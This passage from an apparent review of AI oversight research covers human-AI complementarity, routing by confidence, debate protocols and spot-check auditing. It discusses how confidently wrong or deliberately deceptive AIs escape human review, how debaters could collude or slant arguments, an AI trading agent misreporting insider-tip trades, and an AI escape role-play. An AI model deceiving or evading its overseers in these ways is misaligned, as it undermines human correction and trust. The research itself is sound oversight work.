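When Xu and colleagues read through individual questions, they found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier. On a question about a long story, people who saw a suggested answer knew what to look for and could find the relevant passage. On tedious problems, such as evaluating a long chain of nested true-or-false statements, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion even though a careful person working alone could have found the right answer. This pattern fits the cost-benefit account of checking, but it rests on a few questions.

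### How total accuracy can hide lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on tasks that resemble the work of overseers. Its 3,957 questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer among three people for each question.

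Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%. The researchers chose tasks because they were difficult for AI, so these figures don't show how often people could correct an AI in ordinary work.

People's mistakes also overlapped less with each model's mistakes than the two models' mistakes did with each other. The correlation between two judges' correctness was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A person can therefore be a more useful second judge than another AI of about the same accuracy.

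What matters for that purpose is the correction rate, or how often people put the AI's errors right. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* is the judge's accuracy where the AI is right, and *k* is the correction rate, then

judge's total accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *k*

Total accuracy can stay the same while *k* falls, if *a* rises enough to offset it. This happened when Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale.

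| Questions | Share of all questions | People right, no help | People right, with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Total accuracy fell by less than a point, but people corrected only about half as many of the AI's mistakes. The share of questions on which they could improve on Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%, which lowered the accuracy a perfect router could have reached from 78% to about 72%. With a second method, which divided questions into subtasks, total accuracy rose, but the correction rate again fell sharply.

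Such a loss is easier to miss when the AI is more accurate. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same fall in the correction rate would lower the judge's total accuracy by only 0.8 points. A rise of less than one point in the judge's accuracy on the questions the AI gets right would hide it.

On a yes-or-no question, a judge who has seen the AI's answer corrects a mistake only by checking the answer and finding it wrong, so the correction rate is (1 − *d*) × *s*. The candidate answers could have lowered this rate by making people defer more, by making their checks worse, or both. The published results don't separate these explanations.

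To avoid steering people, the researchers listed the candidates in random order and hid the AI's ranking and confidence. But when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions and 16% on the questions about users' preferences. The rationales may have revealed which answer the AI ranked first, or the wrong answer may have appealed to people for the same reasons the AI ranked it first.

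The losses included cases that matter for safety. When people judged detailed, unsafe plans for a household robot, their accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

### What the comparison cannot establish

The assistance may not have caused all of these differences. Shi and colleagues tested the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care.

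On one set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26 points with the candidate answers, probably in part because the candidates were poor. The Sonnet that wrote them could not search the web, but the Sonnet used for comparison could. On a set about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, where people knew much less than the AI, accuracy rose by more than 30 points.

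Still, the fall in corrections is large, and it matches the effect of reasoning and labels in the fact-checking study, which used a separate group of raters for each condition. It is reasonable to expect candidate answers to reduce corrections in a similar task, but not to rely on the exact size of the fall.

### Why routers miss the corrections

Even when the person has no assistance, somebody has to decide when to believe the person and when to believe the AI. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human or assisted judge. For each, they routed questions between the judge and the AI using the rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. On average, routing was still 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two for every question.

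Some combinations helped. For unaided people and Sonnet, a simple rule that used the answer from whichever side had more internal agreement raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%. Choosing the more accurate side on every question would have raised it to 79.1%.

To beat the AI, a router has to find cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and it can easily replace right answers with wrong ones instead. Sonnet's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, and agreement among the three people was an even weaker signal of whether they were right. Some routers hardly used people. One that sent them the questions Gemini was unsure about still kept Gemini's answer 98% of the time.

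The missed corrections were concentrated in safety and deception tasks. On three such sets of questions, the main routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five sets. Often the AI had given the same wrong answer every time, so the router did not flag it as uncertain. On unsafe instructions for the household robot, Sonnet's unanimous wrong answers prevented 39 corrections that people would have made.

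The main weakness of routing by confidence as a method of oversight is that it raises the deference rate to 100% for mistakes the AI is confident about, even though it lowers the rate for mistakes the AI has doubts about. If an AI misleads its overseer deliberately, or has learned a mistake thoroughly, its wrong answers may never reach a person.

An alternative is to assign questions to people or AI by type. Xu and colleagues noticed that people caught an AI tutor coaxing users into finding a researcher's email address, while AI was better at catching suspicious links. They suggested sending cases of social manipulation to people and technical threats to AI. Shi and colleagues turned these and other patterns into written rules and had a language model apply them to the new questions. This routing was about one point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.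 The earlier patterns apparently did not carry over well to new tasks.

Assistance can also lead people to the wrong answer on cases that a router was right to send them. In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated tips from an insider, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted on them directly. The answer key classed the report as not deceptive because it disclosed the tips, and all three unaided raters also judged it not deceptive. Sonnet classed it as deceptive, but with low enough confidence that a router passed the case to people. The three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all made the same mistake as Sonnet, though they were less confident than the unaided raters. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common the problem is.

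### Links, passages and contradictions

If verdicts and rationales draw people towards the AI's answer, a developer can give them material more useful for testing it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

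| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to match people's intuitions. Explanations made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers. Links were the only addition that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

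People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. For those who did, links made checking easier and gave them an independent source to compare with the answer, which should lower *d* and raise *s*. Forty-five participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. But some took the mere presence of links as a sign that the answer was credible, which raises *d*. The links in the experiment led to real and relevant pages, which is not always true of the sources that AI systems cite.

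Passages quoted on the screen save people from having to open a link. In the fact-checking study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw three paragraphs from an article judged answers about as accurately as people who had the whole article, and did so faster. The researchers chose the paragraphs with a standard search method that looks for words shared with the AI's answer. An AI's explanation also saved time, but it made people less likely to notice errors.

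The passages therefore made each check easier without making it much worse, whereas the explanations lowered the catch rate. However, the paragraph that refutes a wrong answer may share few words with it, so the passages people see may leave it out. Irons and colleagues suggest showing people the whole source for more complex answers.

An answer sometimes contains evidence of its own mistake. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

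People catch more errors when there is a visible contradiction, and they can do so without outside knowledge. But the researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, so the effect may partly reflect the three questions involved. Overseers also can't count on such clues lasting, because training on human approval can remove them, as it did for Wen and colleagues' reading model.

### Showing how unsure the AI is

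An AI could instead tell people how likely it is to be wrong and let them decide what to check. If people checked doubtful answers more carefully, *d* would fall more for wrong answers than for right ones, which is also the goal of routing.

In the fact-checking work of Jain and colleagues, raters in some groups saw the AI's confidence as a percentage with a label such as "low", and could read an explanation of what it meant. The score was never above 62% on the 280 doubtful sentences, yet people who saw it beside the verdict still overrelied on the AI. Hiding the score doesn't solve the problem either, since people in the later study made fewer corrections when they saw candidate answers without scores.

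Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." as a sign that words may convey uncertainty better than numbers. Kim and colleagues, summarising earlier research on such phrases and on highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer, report that only some ways of showing uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately. No display can be more useful than the confidence estimate it shows. For the deception transcripts, even a perfectly clear display would not have helped people tell which judgements to doubt.

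### Judging before the AI's answer appears

Overseers can also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then decide whether to change it. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring people to decide first can reduce overreliance. Shi and colleagues propose the method for oversight tasks but have not tested it.

Having judges commit to an answer before they see the AI's mainly changes the deference rate. They cannot defer to an answer they have not seen, so *d* is zero for the first judgement, provided that they try to answer instead of guessing. The catch rate stays at what they can manage unaided, which in the study by Shi and colleagues was enough to correct 36.7% of Sonnet's mistakes. A developer who stored the first judgements would keep those corrections even if the judges later adopted the AI's answer, and could have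 someone recheck the cases where the first judgement and the AI disagreed.

The method takes time on every answer, including the many that the AI gets right. It also does little to help people who cannot answer the question themselves. If they guess, they will often disagree with right answers, which raises the false-rejection rate.

A first judgement doesn't guarantee a good final one, either. The freelancers in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave an opinion before they read GPT-4's answer, but still became more confident in its wrong answers. Because they all gave a first opinion, the experiment cannot show whether doing so helped. Shi and colleagues recommend trying the method on answers about which the AI is confidently wrong, because routing by confidence keeps those answers away from people.

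## Debate between AI systems

People who see one AI's answer can adopt it without judging it. In a *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers, so the person judging has to choose between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

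### A worked example

Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are up to a million. One AI, Alice, answers 78,499. Another, Bob, answers 78,498, which is correct. The judge has no time to test a million numbers, but can settle the disagreement with a method adapted from Irving and colleagues.

1. Each AI splits its total in two. Alice counts 41,538 primes up to 500,000 and 36,961 above it. Bob counts 41,538 and 36,960. The judge checks that each pair adds up to the total.
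2. The AIs agree about the lower half, so each disputes the other's count for the upper half. They split that half in two, find a part where their counts differ, and carry on in the same way.
3. After no more than 20 splits, a single number remains. Alice says that 999,997 is prime, and Bob says that it is 757 × 1,321.
4. The judge multiplies 757 by 1,321, gets 999,997, and rules for Bob.

Alice cannot avoid being caught by choosing her numbers more cleverly. If her total is wrong and her two parts add up to it, at least one part must also be wrong. The same is true each time a wrong part is split, down to the last number. Bob only has to keep giving the right counts.

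Most questions do not divide this neatly, but a debate can still narrow them. In another example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the two sides think will decide the question, rather than every argument for and against both places.

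### Why debate might reduce deference

A judge who sees two conflicting answers has no single authority to follow, which should lower the deference rate. The judge also has a smaller claim to check, which should raise the catch rate. For example, multiplying two numbers is much easier than counting the primes up to a million.

These benefits depend on the judge being able to settle the last disputed step, and on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that only experiments can establish whether this holds in a given setting. The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence. If two AIs disagree about a coin toss and the judge never sees the coin, their arguments cannot help the judge decide which of them is right.

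Even in a good debate, the judge accepts a great deal unchecked. In the prime-number example, the judge never examined the count for the lower half because neither AI disputed it. If both AIs make the same mistake, or cooperate to hide one, the judge will not hear about it. The judge still defers to whatever the two AIs agree on, which is safer than deferring to one AI's answer only if the two really are opponents.

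Debate is mainly a training method, so after training the AI can answer questions without a debate. Ordinary users would still defer to it, but its training would have rewarded answers that held up when an opponent argued against them.

### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The judge in this result is a program with limited running time, which can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only easy questions. With one AI to propose solutions, it can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a very large sudoku.

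If two AIs debate perfectly, the same judge can answer any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is the best one, but can count the score after two perfect players finish the game from there.

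Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every such problem. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning argument. In their one small experiment, two programs debated which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate.

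### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-number example, Bob can always say which half of Alice's count is wrong, because he knows the right count for each half. Real debaters may lack that knowledge. Suppose Alice presents a 1,000-step argument that a chemical is safe, and one step is wrong. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but cannot find the faulty step. If he challenges a step at random, the judge will almost certainly find it sound and rule for Alice.

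This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how the debater on the wrong side can build long, complicated arguments that the other debater cannot rebut simply. Alice may not know where the flaw is either, so asking her more questions might not reveal it. The judge cannot reject every argument that is too long to check, because a sound argument of the same length would look the same. The catch rate can therefore be close to zero even if the judge assesses every disputed step correctly.

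Researchers later tried to prove that honest debaters can win with realistic amounts of computing. In the original result, the honest side might have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do for a long question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially (the modest growth described above), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

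*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one of these protocols in detail. Alice works through a long procedure in which some steps call for human judgement, such as whether a witness is believable. At each step, she states how likely the answer is to be yes. Bob makes his own estimate, then either accepts hers or stops the debate. If he stops it, the judge collects a sample of human judgements on that step alone and compares the result with Alice's estimate.

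The proof requires that small errors at individual steps have a limited effect on the final answer. Even in the most favourable case it covers, its formula gives about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. Mathematicians often choose generous constants to keep a proof simple, so a real debate might need far fewer, but the proof is not a practical guide to using human time.

Holland and colleagues also describe prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and co-authors that deals with obfuscated arguments directly. An honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates for individual steps. Some important arguments may fail this test. For example, if a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps to be right and each is 99.9% certain,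 the conclusion is only 37% certain.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. Suppose a yes-or-no answer comes from a calculation with a million small logical steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits (ones and zeros) to learn which step Bob means, and three more for Alice's result at that step and the two inputs to it. For a billion steps, the total would rise from 23 bits to only 33.

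More generally, they proved that this slow, logarithmic growth is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The result again assumes perfect debaters, and bits don't measure human effort, since one hard judgement can take a day. Each verdict also depends on a single check, so a judge who gets 30% of these checks wrong will get 30% of the verdicts wrong, however good the debaters are.

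### Human judges and hidden stories

The first experiments on debates about long texts found no clear benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) later found one. The study recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, and used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which software confirmed as genuine.

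For comparison, the researchers tested *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The expert was assigned the wrong answer about half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues later ran a similar test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with AI models arguing in front of human and AI judges.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help, % correct | Consultancy, % correct | Debate, % correct |
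|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, and the debates were about a third shorter. Debate had no such advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and often repeated quotations it had already used.

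Khan and colleagues improved the arguments by having the model write 16 versions of each one and submitting the version that a model rated most persuasive. People with the story in front of them had scored 89% on similar questions, and the study's human judges came close to that. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy. When judges were at least 75% sure, as they were on about two-thirds of the questions, they were right 94% of the time.

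These results apply only to judges who could understand the document if they had it. A debate about a hidden story is partly a search for quotations that refute the other side. In the error analysis by Khan and colleagues, the most common problem in debates that judges got wrong was that the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. A better debater could choose better ones, but they would not help a judge who could not understand them.

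The judges also relied on the software to confirm the quotations. When the researchers removed this feature in a test with an AI judge, accuracy fell, because a debater defending the wrong answer could more easily make things up.

### How judges respond to a lone adviser

The consultancy results are useful on their own because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Consultancy with an assigned answer is a harsher test than ordinary use, since the adviser is wrong half the time, but it lets researchers measure how often judges accept right and wrong answers from the same adviser.

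These figures come from the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran with human judges. The approval rate for skilled people arguing for the right answer, and the gap in that row, are estimates based on the other published figures.

| Adviser | Judges accepted right answers | Judges accepted wrong answers | Acceptance gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Skilled people | about 88% | 40% | about 0.48 | 74% |

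Judges agreed with the skilled people more often than with GPT-4, whether the adviser was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. The difference was larger for wrong answers, so the acceptance gap was narrower with people. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges who caught it lying could tell that it was arguing for the wrong answer. The overall difference in judges' accuracy between the two kinds of adviser could be due to chance, since there were only 76 consultancies with GPT-4 and 96 with people.

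Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test with an AI judge. They made their consultants more persuasive by choosing the best of a growing number of attempts. The judge agreed with the consultants more often and became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. More persuasive debaters, by contrast, made the judge more accurate.

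The researchers did not repeat the full comparison with human judges. But in a smaller experiment, two weaker consultants were less persuasive to people than GPT-4 Turbo, and debates between the weaker models led to less accurate verdicts.

Judges who believe a strong consultant may still have tried to check its answer. Khan and colleagues read every wrong human verdict. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the key evidence. In only 14%, the judge had gone along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. Most of the judges who were wrong had looked for mistakes, but the consultant controlled what they could find. In this setting, a persuasive adviser mainly makes judges less likely to catch mistakes when they check.

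An adviser normally argues for the answer it believes, not one that a researcher has assigned. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this case by having AI judges evaluate a consultant that chose its own answer. The judges were about equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong, so their acceptance gap was close to zero.

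The judges' accuracy still looked respectable because the consultant chose the right answer on 84% to 88% of the text questions. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges did slightly worse when that answer was right but much better when it was wrong. On questions about a hidden article, however, the judges were more accurate overall with the consultant alone, another case in which agreeing with the AI raises accuracy.

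### When the judge can see everything

In many of the cases that matter for oversight, the overseer can read every line of a program or proof but cannot tell whether it is right. Kenton and colleagues also studied this situation, using nine sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, science and logic. All the judges were AI models, and most were weaker than the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, but letting the judge read the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate brought little or no improvement over the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate was unfamiliar to these models because developers had trained them to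 answer questions directly. Adding more rounds of argument did not improve the results.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions in which debate does help a judge that can see everything. In their version, an AI proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic, which is the same model in a different role, then says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. A weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is right.

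The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule behind a pattern on a grid. The researchers could check every answer automatically. They scored judges on a scale that gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy for three of the five model pairs and made no clear difference for the other two.

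The researchers also tested a shorter version, in which the judge saw the solution with or without a single critique. They read samples of the transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the solution itself. The table shows how the critique changed the judges' verdicts, and how often judges had worked through the solution when their verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in acceptance gap | Judge checked, no critique | Judge checked, with critique |
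|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +1.8 points | −35.0 points | +0.37 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 points | −20.5 points | +0.33 | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 points | +8.5 points | +0.25 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.9 points | +4.5 points | −0.04 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +3.4 points | −0.6 points | +0.04 | 61% | 25% |

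For the first three pairs, the critique widened the acceptance gap considerably. Two of those judges had been approving too many wrong solutions, and the critique gave them specific reasons to reject some, such as an input on which a program fails. The other judge, Opus 4.5, had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the critique mainly led it to accept more of them. The small changes in the gap for the last two pairs could be due to chance.

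The last two judges show how debate can fail to counter deference. They mostly stopped checking solutions once they had a critique, and summarised it instead. If every unchecked solution counts as deference, gpt-oss-20B's deference rate rose from about 33% to 84%. Both judges' scores barely changed, because the critic was about as good as the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so following its opinion gave much the same results as checking.

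Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic evaluates solutions better than the judge does and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In all five pairs of models in their experiment, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The judges that benefited from debate ended up about as accurate as the critic. That would be a good result for a developer with a trustworthy critic, but a judge that copied the critic's opinion would be just as accurate.

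Debate helped a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge of the programming problems, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The advantage shrank because the larger model did much better than the smaller one without a critic, but only about as well with one.

Telling a judge to check harder can also backfire. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example before deciding and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. In some cases the smaller judge invented a failing example, made an arithmetic mistake while tracing it, and overruled two debaters who had both correctly said the solution was right. The extra checking raised the false-rejection rate. When the researchers removed these instructions and others like them, the same judge scored 8 points higher in consultancy, and debate's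 advantage fell to 7.3 points.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals changed few verdicts, and the judges that benefited reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time without them. A second consultant arguing for its own solution was no substitute for a critic, even though it used as much computing power. For labelling answers, the useful part of debate may therefore be a single independent objection. Rebuttals might still matter in training, when debaters learn from their opponents, but the researchers did not train any models.

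It is less clear whether people would check a critic's objection or just repeat it. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw arguments for both answers before a chat corrected more of the model's mistakes but were not clearly more accurate overall.

### Overseeing stronger debaters

For debate to work on AI systems that surpass people, judges must keep up as the debaters improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with AI judges and debaters of many different strengths. The study used Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven. It measured general ability with a public ranking of chatbots.

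On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating popular falsehoods, judges became better at judging debates as their general ability rose. Debaters' ratings stayed flat as their ability rose, which the researchers expected because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on another neither side improved much. The debaters' flat rating is encouraging because a developer can then improve oversight by improving the judge.

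Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 80% of the time succeed together 64% of the time. For a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, they estimated that oversight with the best number of stages would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 10.0% in finding a deliberate flaw in computer code, and 9.4% in a role-play where an AI tries to escape.

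Debate did best by a wide margin, but a 51.7% success rate is a weak safeguard. The researchers modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge guessing in a single stage would be right half the time. The success rates fell further when the difference in ability was larger. The calculation also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

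### Correct verdicts and slanted arguments

A debate can end in the right verdict and still influence what else the judge believes. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using only true statements, while choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict on the bridge but may also form an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated and the opponent had no reason to challenge.

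Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this problem using the protocol in which Alice estimates the likelihood of a yes at each step. Alice can raise or lower all her estimates slightly to signal something unrelated to the question. Honest estimates also vary a little, because they come from samples, so Bob cannot object to a small enough shift. They proved that such shifts barely affect Alice's chance of winning, while the information they carry adds up over the debate. The guaranteed amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until it reaches a ceiling.

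The proof measures how much information reaches the judge. It does not show that the judge would notice the signal or believe something false as a result, and the researchers did not test the idea on people or AI models. But it identifies a kind of influence that a measure of accuracy cannot detect, since every verdict may be right.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many rounds. Averaging helps reveal a constant slant because honest errors tend to cancel out. Under this rule, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose slant is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Bob can detect smaller slants by challenging longer stretches of debate. He needs more than 256 rounds to detect the shifts that the original rules are certain to let through, and the judge has to examine all of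 those rounds to settle the dispute.

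## Spot-checks

A debate depends on an opponent who can show the judge where an answer is wrong. Without one, an overseer can pick a few answers at random and examine each thoroughly. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 answers a month and a developer can pay for 300 hours of expert time. The experts could look at every answer for just under two minutes. In a *spot-check*, they instead spend an hour on each of 300 random answers, which might be long enough to redo a calculation or run a program on unusual inputs. A laboratory could likewise test a random few of the proteins an AI recommends, even if the tests take months.

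### What a clean sample shows

Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *s* the catch rate and *n* the number of answers checked. Each check exposes a mistake with probability *e* × *s*, so the chance of finding at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − *e* × *s*)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are wrong, 300 perfect checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If each check catches only 30% of mistakes, the chance drops to about 59%.

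Finding no mistakes in a sample also limits how high the error rate can plausibly be. If the rate were above about 3/*n*, *n* perfect checks would find a mistake more than 95% of the time. An overseer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 checks. If the checks catch only a fraction *s* of mistakes, the limit is 3/(*s* × *n*). These limits hold only for a random sample. Experts who pick suspicious-looking answers may find more mistakes, but they can't infer the overall error rate from them.

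Random sampling doesn't stop the experts from deferring. An auditor who accepts a share *d* of the sampled answers without judging them has an overall catch rate of (1 − *d*) × *s*. The table shows the effect on 300 checks when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

| Auditor | Overall catch rate | Chance of finding a mistake | Limit on the error rate after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every mistake | 1 | 95% | 1% |
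| Catches 30% of mistakes | 0.3 | 59% | 3.3% |
| Catches 30%, but defers on two answers in three | 0.1 | 26% | 10% |

The last auditor will usually report a clean sample. A developer who takes that report at face value will believe the error rate is below 1%, but the evidence rules out only rates above 10%.

Thorough checks also miss many mistakes because they cover so few answers. Perfectly checking 300 of the 10,000 answers will find about three of the 100 mistakes. Glancing at every answer would find as many if a glance caught 3% of mistakes, and ten if it caught 10%. Glancing is better for removing mistakes that show on the surface. Only the thorough sample gives any idea of how common the mistakes are that a glance almost never catches.

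About 97 mistakes remain in the 9,700 answers nobody examined. But the developer can train only on the verdicts for the 300 sampled answers. The acceptance gap among those 300 depends on how well the auditors check, and the unread answers do not reduce it.

### Making wrong answers unprofitable

Spot-checks can also reduce mistakes in the unread answers, if whoever produces them has something to lose. Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. Suppose a contractor can save effort by handing in a wrong answer that looks right. Let *g* be the gain if nobody notices, *P* the penalty if somebody does, and *p* the share of answers that the client checks. The client exposes a wrong answer with probability *p* × *s*, so the contractor can expect to gain (1 − *p* × *s*) × *g* and lose *p* × *s* × *P*. Wrong answers stop paying when

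*p* × *s* × (*g* + *P*) > *g*

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a client whose checks catch every mistake has to check just over 10% of answers, and one whose checks catch 30% of mistakes has to check just over a third. The deferring auditor catches 10% of mistakes, so even checking every answer isn't quite enough.

A larger penalty can make up for fewer or poorer checks, but it also falls on people whose right answers are wrongly rejected. If checks reject right answers at a rate *f*, the condition becomes *p* × [*s* × (*g* + *P*) − *f* × *P*] > *g*. When *s* and *f* are equal, no penalty is large enough to meet this condition.

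In AI training, *g* and *P* are amounts of reward, and the condition describes which answers training favours on average. It assumes that the AI could have given a correct answer instead, so it applies more when the AI cuts corners than when a question is beyond its ability.

### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

When wrong answers become rare, reviewers have less reason to check for them. Yin, Su and Li analyse how much an employer has to pay reviewers to keep checking in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). The reviewers see an AI's answer and can either submit it unchanged or make an effort to find and correct mistakes. The employer can see whether the final answer is right, but can't see the effort.

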